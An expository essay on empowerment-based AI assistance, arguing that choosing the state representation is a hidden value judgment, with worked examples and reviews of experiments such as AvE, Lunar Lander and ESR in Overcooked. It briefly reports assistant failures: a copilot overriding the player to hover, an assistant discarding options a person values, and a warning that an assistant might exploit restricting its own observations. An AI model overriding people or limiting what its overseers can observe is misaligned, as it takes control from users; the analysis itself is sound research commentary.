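# State representation as a value judgment in empowerment-based assistance

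## What empowerment measures and where states come in

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, partly so that an artificial agent could prefer some situations to others without being given a task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them the option of opening one later. Researchers have since applied the measure to assistance. An empowerment-maximizing assistant, which may be a robot or software, looks for actions that give a *person* more influence over the future, and the person decides how to use that influence.

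The more familiar approach is reward inference, in which the assistant watches the person, estimates what she wants, and acts on the estimate. In the usual formal version, called an assistance game, the two work toward a shared reward whose content only the person knows. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which reports the first experiments on empowerment-based assistance with real users, describes two problems with this approach. The person may not behave as the assistant's model of her assumes, or her actual goal may be missing from the list of goals the assistant considers. Either way, the assistant can end up helping with the wrong goal. The paper instead proposes a goal-agnostic assistant, which removes obstacles for the person without forming any belief about which goal she has.

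*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) is a recent version for coding assistants. It starts from programs that people wrote and uses a pre-trained language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of text is, given what comes before it. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, so the assistant fills in boilerplate and stops about where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

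### From bits to options

The definition needs two ideas from information theory. The first is mutual information, the number of bits one variable tells you about another. Write $H(Y)$ for the entropy of $Y$, which is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone observes anything, and $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Then

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

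A person tosses a coin to set a two-position switch that controls a lamp. If the switch works, its position determines whether the lamp is on, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the person always leaves the switch on. The position never varies, so it carries no information about anything, and the mutual information is 0 even though the switch works perfectly. To measure what she *could* do, one takes the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. Engineers use it to say how much data a noisy line can carry. Here the environment plays the part of the line: actions go in at one end and a later state comes out at the other. The person's empowerment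 in situation $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is her action (or a whole sequence of actions, treated as one block), $S'$ is the state afterwards, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over actions. The maximizing distribution is only a measuring device. As Du and colleagues stress, it never generates any behavior, and nobody expects the person to act at random.

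The assistant chooses its own actions through a second maximization that contains this one, picking actions that bring the person into situations where $\mathcal{E}$ is high. In practice, Du and colleagues multiply $\mathcal{E}$ by a weight and add it to an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions.

One variant of empowerment omits the inner maximum. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compute the mutual information under the behavior that the person and the assistant actually show, because they have samples only of that behavior, and call the result effective empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, keep that name and call the original quantity potential empowerment. The difference matters a good deal for computation, since they know of no one who has maximized potential empowerment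 at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings. It matters much less for the choice of state representation, because $S'$ appears in both formulas.

When every action has exactly one result, the formula collapses into counting. Once the action is known, nothing about $S'$ is uncertain, so $H(S' \mid A, s) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S' \mid s)$. If the person can reach $N$ different states, this entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it equals $\log_2 N$ when all $N$ are equally likely. She can make them equally likely, by picking one action for each reachable state and choosing uniformly among those. Hence

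$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 N.$$

Four reachable states give 2 bits, eight give 3, and each further doubling adds one more. With noise, this count is only approximate, because outcomes that the person cannot reliably steer toward contribute less. This is why the unreliable lamp gives about half a bit.

Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes a person can reach, however many actions lead to them. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in front of several doors. One is too small for the person to use, and another leads to the same location as a door that the robot could open anyway. Opening either adds nothing to the person's empowerment.

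### The state is a description

The second of those doors adds no empowerment because the two doors lead to the same place, and so to the same state. But that holds only if the state records just the person's location. If it also recorded the route the person took, the second door would bring new outcomes and the robot would have a reason to open it, even though the building and the person hadn't changed.

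This dependence has been in the definition from the start. Klyubin and his co-authors defined empowerment using the channel from an agent's actions to its *sensors*, so Salge and colleagues describe it as a combined measure of an agent's control over its environment and its ability to perceive that control. They illustrate the role of perception with a grid that has a box in the middle. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its empowerment measures what it can bring about in five steps.

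If the agent can push the box but its sensors report only its own position, every cell of the grid gets the same score. If the sensors also report the box's position, the cells near the box score highest, because two paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent's actions have the same effect on the world in both cases. If the box cannot move, the cells around it score lower because it blocks the agent's way, whether or not the sensors report its position.

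In assistance the sensor reading becomes whatever description of the person's situation the assistant works with. For the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues the state is the program text, so two programs that differ only in the name of a variable are two states. It helps to write the description as a function $f$ that takes a full situation and returns a record of it, the state representation. What the assistant really maximizes is then

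$$\mathcal{E}_f(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; f(S') \mid s).$$

Two situations with the same record under $f$ count as one outcome. A representation is finer than another if it separates situations that the other treats as the same, and coarser if the reverse is true. Salge and colleagues already treat the choice of representation as a way to influence an agent's behavior. They suggest computing an agent's empowerment from a location sensor to get it to concentrate on changing its location.

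### What a coarser description can and cannot do

One general fact constrains all this. The data-processing inequality states that no processing of a signal can add information about where the signal came from. The person's action affects the record only by way of the situation it produces, so for any $f$

$$I(A; f(S') \mid s) \le I(A; S' \mid s).$$

The proof is short, and it also shows the size of the loss. Since $S'$ determines $f(S')$, the information that $S'$ carries about the action splits into two parts:

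$$I(A; S' \mid s) = I(A; f(S') \mid s) + I(A; S' \mid f(S'), s).$$

The last term is how much more one could learn about the action from the differences that $f$ discards, and it is never negative. The inequality therefore holds for every $p(a)$, including the one that gives the maximum, so $\mathcal{E}_f(s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$ in every situation. In a deterministic world this is nearly obvious, because merging outcomes cannot increase their number.

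The loss is zero when $f$ is one-to-one, because $f$ then only renames the states (see the information-theory notes on MIT OpenCourseWare). In a deterministic world, it is also zero when $f$ drops only things that the person's actions cannot affect, which is why the sensors could leave out the immovable box without lowering the score. The loss can also be total. *What Is Worth Representing* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for an agent that edits its own model of the world. It describes a case where $n$ edits produce $n$ different models, which gives a score of $\log n$ bits, but all $n$ models succeed and fail at the same goals. If the state records only those successes and failures, the score drops to zero.

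Choosing $f$ by its score is not a sensible procedure, because the inequality means that the finest available record always scores at least as high as any other. A record can be so fine that it is useless. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then counts as a separate outcome, so every situation with the same actions available gets the same score. In their ten-by-ten maze, with five actions and five steps, that score would be about 11.6 bits in every cell. A record of location alone gives between 3.46 and 5.52 bits depending on the cell, and an agent can act on those differences. So $f$ has to be chosen some other way. As Dai and colleagues point out, ordinary empowerment guides how an agent acts within a representation that is already fixed.

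By the inequality, coarsening $f$ never raises a situation's score. But an assistant compares different situations under one description, and coarsening can reverse their order, because it may remove nearly all of one situation's score and none of another's.

### A door and five tiles

In an invented example, a person sits in a room with a locked door, and an assistant has time to do one of two things for her. It can unlock the door, which lets her end up in any of 4 places, counting the room itself. Or it can give her 5 tiles in a fixed row, each with a light side and a dark side. She can turn each tile either way, which makes $2^5 = 32$ arrangements, but she stays in the room. Everything is deterministic, so the empowerment score for each option is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

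| What $f$ records | Unlock the door | Hand over the tiles | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her location and the tiles | 2 bits | 5 bits | Tiles |
| Her location only | 2 bits | 0 bits | Door |
| The tiles only | 0 bits | 5 bits | Tiles |

No entry in the lower two rows exceeds the full-record entry above it, as the inequality requires. But the choice changes between the first row and the second. The person wants the same thing throughout, and the calculation does not use that information.

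The assistant's choice can switch even if $f$ still includes the tiles. Suppose $f$ records her location and *how many* tiles show their light side. The count has six possible values, so the tiles are worth about 2.6 bits and the assistant still hands them over. If $f$ instead records her location and only whether the first tile is light, the tiles are worth 1 bit and the assistant chooses the door. Either version of $f$ would look like reasonable engineering.

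Using the full record also sets a relative weight for tiles and places that nobody chose on purpose. One more tile adds as much empowerment as doubling the number of places she can reach, including the room. If the alternative were five tiles, the assistant would unlock the door only if that brought the number of places above 32. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a theorem with the same structure in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

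### Two errors

Suppose the person wants lunch and the kitchen is behind the door. With the full record, the assistant brings her tiles. It is rewarded for adding options nobody wants, because $f$ separates outcomes that she regards as interchangeable. The tiles are a controllable feature, a part of the state that her actions can change whether or not anyone cares about it. Real surroundings contain many such features. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. Ji and colleagues make a related point about agents in general: without outside information, empowerment distinguishes states only by how controllable they are, so a state can score arbitrarily high and still be almost no help in obtaining the outcomes that matter.

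Suppose instead that she designs mosaics and has been waiting all morning to try out a pattern. If the record includes only her location, the assistant unlocks the door and leaves the tiles in the cupboard. This is the other error, missing options people do want. It does more than rank her options badly, because the assistant has no reason to protect tiles that score 0 bits. If they were already on her table and throwing them away opened up one more place for her to go, the assistant would throw them away. Its scores would show no loss, because $f$ gives the same record with or without the pattern.

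Adding detail to $f$ helps the mosaic designer, but it also leads the assistant to bring tiles to the woman who wants lunch. Removing detail helps her but hurts the designer. A single $f$ can also record detail that doesn't matter to a person while leaving out detail that does. If it records only the tiles, the woman gets five of them, and the locked door between her and the kitchen doesn't affect the score.

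## The case for counting states without asking what people value

Someone has to choose $f$, and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) claims to offer a way to leave that choice to the agent. The paper illustrates the problem with a reader who can turn a page with her left hand or her right. If only the page visible at the end counts, the two actions have the same result. If her sensations along the way also count, the results differ, because she sees and feels a different hand move. We can't use information theory to decide which answer is right, because it measures how well actions control outcomes only after someone has specified the outcomes.

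Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv count two outcomes as different if the agent's own sensors register a difference. They take this from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. It doesn't matter what an outside observer could distinguish. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of its firing, even indirectly, that control adds nothing to your empowerment.

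Empowerment was meant to replace hand-built utility functions, which a designer has to rework for every new system and task. Sugar lets a bacterium do more things, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. A measure that uses only sensors and actuators can treat these different goods alike. It also doesn't need anyone outside to assign meaning to the states, which the 2005 paper calls its greatest power. Salge and colleagues later described the same goal as a utility function that applies to any agent, refers to no task, and can be computed by the agent from local knowledge. They add that a user must still make several choices when applying it, which can affect the result.

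The early experiments gave some support to the idea that empowerment can identify useful places, such as those near a box or in central parts of a maze, without anyone specifying that they are valuable. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used the grid with a box described above. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can push and perceive, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. In a maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, which made them good starting points for a journey.

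The extra bits disappear when the agent's sensors don't detect the box. This is correct under the sensor-based definition, because an agent that never perceives the box has no perceptible control over it.

### Where the sensors come from

For animals, the natural answer is evolution. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who wrote the 2005 papers, tested a version of this by evolving a sensor. An agent moved on a grid around a source whose signal weakened with distance. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 nearby points and reported which point had the strongest. An evolutionary search altered the layout of these points and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment, after a small penalty for each point used.

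Near the source, the winning sensors reported the agent's approximate position relative to it. The agent's score at the source was 4.32 bits, the most that a sensor with 20 readings allows. Farther out, where a few steps changed the agent's relative position only slightly, the winning sensors reported little more than the source's direction. The representation adapted to what the agent could control, without a designer deciding where displacement mattered and where direction did.

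But it had adapted only to control. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash served no purpose. So evolving the sensors doesn't remove controllable features that nobody cares about, and may add some.

The sensor-based definition is still in use. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2026) measures an agent's empowerment by the agent's effect on its own later observations. Its formal exposition begins by assuming that "we have already agreed" on the set of possible observations. This assumption is harmless when an agent computes its own empowerment, because its sensors are already given, but an assistant computing a person's empowerment needs a model of her sensors, which somebody has to build.

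### Protecting people without defining harm

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) makes the fullest case for giving robots this job. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to prevent harm to people, to obey them, and to preserve itself, in that order of priority. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand the word "harm", and courts still argue about what it covers. Salge and Polani propose three channel capacities that serve roughly the same purposes without any language. To protect a person, the robot maximizes her empowerment, the capacity from her actions to her own sensors. To stay responsive to her, it maximizes what they call transfer empowerment, the capacity from her actions to the robot's sensors. To preserve itself, it maximizes its own empowerment.

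In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. The robot has a reason to stand there only when she is close enough for the beam to restrict her movement. Her empowerment falls if the robot comes too near her, because it is then in her way. Nobody wrote a rule about lasers or personal space. Death needs no special rule either, because a dead person's actions have no effects. Her empowerment would be zero, so the robot avoids anything that would kill her.

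Salge and Polani present this as a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behavior. They point out that a robot with a short time horizon can stop a bullet but would have no reason to support an environmental law that restricts people now to spare them damage later. They also cite experiments on human manual control that linked low empowerment with frustration and high empowerment with better performance, which suggests that empowerment has something to do with what people care about.

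In discussing partial sensor empowerment, Salge and Polani largely concede that the choice of $f$ is a value judgment. Choosing which sensors to include, they write, amounts to "assigning which distinctions between states of the world should be considered relevant." An agent that senses only its position will care only about mobility, while one that can see might also care about which views it can reach. When the agent is a person, the choice of sensors greatly affects which of her capacities the robot protects. In animals, sensors that register irrelevant things tend to disappear through evolution. Robots usually have more sensors than they need, so Salge and Polani suggest that designers keep those "associated with capabilities worth preserving," which requires someone to judge which capabilities those are.

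Their simulations depend on such a choice, because they let the person's sensors register only her position and the robot's sensors only the robot's. If both could sense everything, her empowerment and the transfer empowerment would be equal, and the robot would have no separate reason to stay responsive to her. They also expect one bit of a person's own empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, so even in this account, bits about different things can differ in value.

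A defender can still argue that this is a much smaller judgment than deciding what each person wants. People's senses are much alike, so engineers could model them once and use the same model for the woman who wants lunch and the woman who designs mosaics. But the woman who wants lunch can also see all 32 arrangements of the five tiles, so a robot that counts everything she can see will bring her tiles. A coarser model would avoid that, but somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

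### Power as a stand-in for goals

Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends empowerment by arguing that most long-run goals are easier to reach with more money, knowledge, health and influence. Agents with very different goals will therefore begin by pursuing much the same things. Researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually discuss it as a danger, because it suggests that an AI with almost any goal would seek power. Cannell argues that, for the same reason, an AI that seeks power *for people* serves their goals, whatever they are. On this view, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed picture of human values, because it "simply needs to empower us."

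The formal version supposes that a person values a future by adding up how good each moment is, with later moments discounted:

$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t\, u(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

When $\gamma$ is small, the next few moments dominate the sum, and the best plan depends on exactly what she likes. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distant future dominates, and the best plan starts by gaining control over that future. This first stage looks similar for most choices of $u$, so Cannell concludes that differences between people's values hardly matter for long-term planning. He also argues that the values that fit empowerment least well are the most likely to change over time, so building a mistaken version of them into a powerful AI could be disastrous.

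As early evidence, Cannell cites experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant increased another agent's choices without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant opened a door for the agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, stepped aside to let the agent enter a tunnel with a reward at the end. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel because an agent inside has few options.

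Cannell rejects the original answer, that what counts is what reaches a person's sensors. By that measure, she can get a very high score from a computer command that repeats whatever she types, or from standing in front of a mirror, because every action produces its own observation. Yet she has no more power over anything else. Cannell therefore prefers to measure the capacity from actions to *states of the world*, as represented in a learned model. This deals with the mirror, because a reflection is only a small part of such a model. It also moves the choice of $f$ from the person's senses to the AI's model, and Cannell says little about which distinctions that model should preserve. Cannell assumes that any powerful AI would have to develop a good approximation of empowerment for its own purposes.

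A second difficulty is that raw channel capacity counts outcomes that a person could not deliberately produce. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You are physically able to type it, so raw channel capacity counts that outcome, even though you have no way of working out what to type. Cannell suggests counting only outcomes that a realistic model predicts the person could find.

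One reader's reply to the essay gives a more extreme example, in which an AI puts you in front of a machine that encrypts everything you do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so your measured control is enormous, but you can't aim for a universe you would like. Cannell's suggestion about realistic models seems to me the right kind of fix, but the assistant would then count only outcomes that the person could identify and pursue, and which outcomes those are depends on how she thinks about them as well as on physics.

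Other readers objected to Cannell's view that status, curiosity and even fun are means to power or forms of it. They argued that people now want fun for its own sake, even though evolution may well have given us a taste for it because playful animals became more capable. An assistant that pursues only power would sacrifice fun whenever the two conflict. Cannell accepted that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, and proposed that an AI learn the short-term part directly. Cannell's own examples of things worth having include an expensive meal eaten alone at home, which an assistant that pursues only empowerment would advise against.

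The convergence argument also doesn't specify $f$. Even if a person with long-run goals benefits from power over the things those goals depend on, it doesn't follow that she benefits from a high score under whatever description the assistant uses. If the description omits the arrangement of the tiles, the assistant will throw away the mosaic designer's tiles however far ahead she plans.

### Help without judging what is good for someone

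Another argument for counting states is moral. Counting them seems to avoid paternalism, which means interfering with a person against her will for her own good. An assistant that acts on what she "really" wants, or on what she would want if she knew more, has to correct her at some point, and the correction rests on someone's idea of how she ought to choose. If one system helps millions of people, its designers' idea could become very hard to dislodge. When an assistant maximizes choice instead, it provides the means and the person chooses the ends.

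Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry a person to the far end or clear a path and let her walk. Either might be appropriate, but only the second leaves her in charge of where she goes. They hope empowerment offers a systematic way to avoid assistants that restrict people by being too helpful.

Supporters of this argument have noticed that it requires a list of choices. Suppose a person without a knife has an apple in front of her. If a robot cuts it into eighths, she has more things to pick up, but she can no longer choose a whole apple. Whether the robot has increased her options depends on how those options are described, which leaves open whether any description could be neutral. The argument does establish that the assistant needn't form a view about what is good for this particular person, though its designers may have formed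 one about what is good for people in general when they decided what counts as an option.

### Trapped behind blocks

*AvE* first applied the idea in simulation. A simulated person on a grid heads straight for a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for her to move stand in the way. The assistant can slide a block into any adjacent free cell. It sees the blocks and the person, but not the goal. To score a situation, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the blocks and the person.

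Du and colleagues compared this with an assistant that keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities as the person moves. They varied the length of the list and whether it contained the true goal. In one scenario two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in another four blocks surround her in the center. Each entry below gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

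| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Variance proxy (explained below) | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
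| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |

Goal inference is the better method when the assistant has a short, correct list of possible goals, because it always succeeds and takes fewer steps. When the list is long or mistaken, goal inference fails in up to half of the trials. In these failures, the assistant pushes a block onto the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new information, and both stay stuck until the trial times out at 1,000 steps. An assistant maximizing empowerment would move the block because it restricts her. The average step counts for goal inference leave out these failed trials, so they make the method look faster than it is.

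The comparison fairly tests what happens when a list of goals is wrong, but not what happens when a list of states is wrong. Du and colleagues assume that the person's goal is one of her possible states, which here are positions on the grid. The score counts her final positions, so it covers every goal she could have. Testing a wrong list of states would require giving her a goal that the score leaves out, such as reaching a cell by a particular route.

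The effect of also counting the positions of the blocks depends on who moves in the sampled trajectories. If only the person moves, the blocks stay where they are and recording their positions adds nothing to her score, as with the immovable box. If the assistant moves too, her score includes arrangements that only the assistant can produce.

### Landing a spacecraft

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues added a software copilot that receives the player's commands and can override them. The copilot observes the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and contact with the ground, along with the player's last 20 actions. It does not observe where the flags are, though its reward depends on a successful landing between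 them. In one version, it also gets a bonus intended as a proxy for empowerment.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also rated the second copilot as making parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it too, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot steadied the craft and took away some of their control over the side thrusters. The evidence that people landed more often with the bonus is strong, but the evidence that they felt more in control is rather weak, even though the method is meant to give people more control.

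To calculate the bonus, the computer simulates ten random sequences of actions from the current situation and takes the variance of the craft's final positions. The copilot also receives velocity, tilt and ground contact, but the bonus ignores all three. A craft that ends up level and nearly still therefore counts the same as one that is upside down and falling fast at the same spot, even though the difference is crucial for landing.

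The choice did little damage here because the copilot's ordinary reward already favored landing. The researchers gave the bonus a weight of only 0.001, which had worked best in trials with simulated pilots. When they made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still reach many places, but landing ends the flight.

Critics of Cannell's essay took the hovering as a general warning, arguing that people often want to give up options, as when a protester has herself tied to a tree. Cannell answered that the game is too short. A real pilot would run out of fuel, and after a safe landing she would have years of other things to do, so over a long enough period landing is the empowering choice. That is a good answer if the assistant's model includes fuel and life after landing, but in the game somebody would have to add both.

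### Scatter in place of a count

Du and colleagues used variance because counting distinct outcomes reveals little when positions are continuous. Almost every simulated flight ends somewhere slightly different, so ten flights give ten outcomes from nearly any starting point. Variance at least distinguishes a wide scatter from a narrow one, and it is quick enough to compute while a person plays. For a simulated pendulum, variance produced a map much like that of true empowerment, with the highest value at the upright position.

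But variance depends on the units. Multiplying a quantity by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, so rescaling one coordinate by 10 makes its variance 100 times as large. Suppose the bonus adds the variances of horizontal position and height, which are 9 and 1 from situation A and 1 and 4 from situation B, all in square meters. A scores 10 and B scores 5, so the bonus steers the copilot toward A. Recording height in tenths of a meter changes the scores to $9 + 100 = 109$ for A and $1 + 400 = 401$ for B, so the bonus steers the copilot toward B instead.

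Measuring one of the craft's coordinates in a different unit changes the variance, even though the craft itself is the same. Mutual information stays the same because a new unit only renames the outcomes. A programmer who uses variance therefore decides how much each coordinate matters by choosing its units, and may do so without noticing.

Variance also gives credit for randomness. For any outcome measured by a single number,

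$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S' \mid A)\big].$$

The first term is the spread from choosing different actions, and the second is noise, the spread that remains when the action is fixed. The bonus includes both, whereas mutual information, $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$, subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the thrusters were dead and gusts of wind threw the craft about, the variance could be large, but the mutual information would be zero.

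In one special case the two measures agree. Suppose the outcome is the effect of the action plus independent noise $N$, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

$$I(A; S') = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S')}{\mathrm{Var}(N)}.$$

If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the denominator is constant, and ranking situations by variance is the same as ranking them by mutual information. Du and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. When the noise varies, the two rankings can be opposite. For example, if the person's actions contribute a variance of 4 in both calm and gusty air, while the noise contributes 1 in calm air and 16 in gusty air, then entering the gusts raises the total variance from 5 to 20 but lowers the mutual information from about 1.16 bits to 0.16. A copilot that follows the variance bonus would therefore steer into the gusts.

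Salge and Polani report that true empowerment tends to draw an agent away from noisy, unpredictable places. The variance bonus can instead draw the agent toward them. Later researchers have replaced the bonus with learned estimates, which remove the need to pick units by hand but introduce a representation that nobody wrote down.

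## The case for learning the representation from data

A short list of numbers describes the craft in Lunar Lander. Nobody has such a list for a kitchen, which holds hundreds of objects, some of them hot, dirty, half empty or past their date. A programmer writing one would also have to decide how finely to record each object. A web browser is harder still to describe, because every page has different parts. Researchers who want empowerment to work in such places argue that a neural network should find the relevant differences during training, instead of people writing the list.

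The network learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an observation. Training adjusts these numbers until they work well for some task, and differences between observations that don't help with the task tend to disappear. The embedding then serves as $f$. The designer no longer has to choose variables and units, but still chooses the task and the data, and both affect which outcomes count as different.

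### Matching beginnings with futures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers the main version of this approach for assistance, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation describes a situation by the situations that tend to follow it. ESR records the assistant and the person acting together, then draws from the record a situation $s$, the assistant's action $a^R$, the person's action $a^H$, and a later situation $g$. To choose $g$, it moves forward from $s$ one step at a time, continuing after each step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stopping, so $\gamma = 0.9$ gives an average gap of ten steps.

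ESR trains three networks, each of which returns a vector:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes a beginning, including what the person did.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ describes the same beginning without the person's action.
- $\psi(g)$ describes the later situation.

Training works like a matching game. Take $N$ beginnings with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the later situations that followed them, with vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The inner product $x_i^\top y_j$ scores how well beginning $i$ fits future $j$. Training adjusts the networks to increase

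$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the networks assign to the true future of beginning $i$ when all $N$ futures are candidates. The second is the probability they assign to the true beginning of future $i$. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the networks learn by contrasting the true match with false ones. ESR does this matching twice, once between $\phi$ and $\psi$ and once between $\phi'$ and $\psi$.

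With enough data and large enough networks, the inner products settle at

$$\phi^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g \mid s, a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Each compares how often $g$ follows this beginning with how often $g$ occurs at all. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $P(g)$ and gives the assistant's reward:

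$$r = (\phi - \phi')^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

The reward is high when the person's action made the future that followed more likely. Its average is the mutual information between her action and the future, up to a constant that does not affect which behavior is best.

For example, suppose a person heads for the kitchen or the garden equally often, but sticking doors send her to the other place 20% of the time. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, the reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.68$ when she gets where she was going and $\log_2(0.2/0.5) \approx -1.32$ when she doesn't, for an average of about 0.28 bits. If the assistant frees the doors, she always gets where she was going and the reward rises to 1 bit. The assistant can therefore learn to free the doors without anyone giving it a list of rooms.

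This repairs both faults of the variance bonus: ESR gives no credit for randomness, and the quantity it estimates doesn't depend on units.

The assistant learns by trial and error to collect this reward over time, while the networks keep learning from the new records. A version that optimized only for immediate reward did far worse in tests, presumably because moving one obstacle often helps only after another has been moved.

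### Blocks and soup

The first tests used the grid on which blocks hem in a simulated person. Du and colleagues had used two blocks, and these tests added versions with five, seven and ten. With two blocks, ESR and the variance method ended up with similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did clearly better, while the variance method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

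The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate play stood in for the person and prepared the dishes, while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The networks received the kitchen as an image-like grid, the kind of input that motivates learning a representation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
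|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR comes first in every layout, but the other methods are weak. In every layout, the random assistant beats the variance method and at least matches reward inference. ESR's lead over the random assistant, which ranges from 21% to 40%, is a fairer measure of its success. That is a real improvement, and ESR achieved it without a list of goals or a simulator of the kitchen.

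In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, because this gave her actions more influence. An assistant designed to make soup as quickly as possible would probably have added its onion to another pot that was nearly full.

These experiments show that a learned representation can support useful help where a hand-made score fails. They don't show how such a representation treats an outcome that matters to a person but rarely occurs in training, since the simulated people wanted the same kind of thing throughout. The researchers did not test ESR with real people. They note that the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, and warn that it might exploit any ability to restrict its own observations.

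### What the embedding keeps

The matching game also determines which situations ESR treats as the same. Two later situations $g$ and $g'$ can share one embedding at no cost to training if

$$\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(g' \mid s, a)}{P(g')}$$

for every beginning in the data, where $a$ stands for both actions. When this holds, learning whether $g$ or $g'$ occurred reveals nothing more about what the person did. Merging them therefore loses no mutual information. In the notation used earlier, $I(A; S' \mid f(S'), s)$ is zero.

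This is a sensible rule for simplifying the representation of a kitchen. If the oven clock shows 12:01 or 12:02 regardless of what anyone does, the embedding can ignore the difference. But the rule refers only to beginnings in the data, and training fits common futures better than rare ones. A future that turns up once in ten thousand draws adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the networks embed it badly. A future that never turns up adds nothing, and its embedding depends on how the networks happen to handle unfamiliar input.

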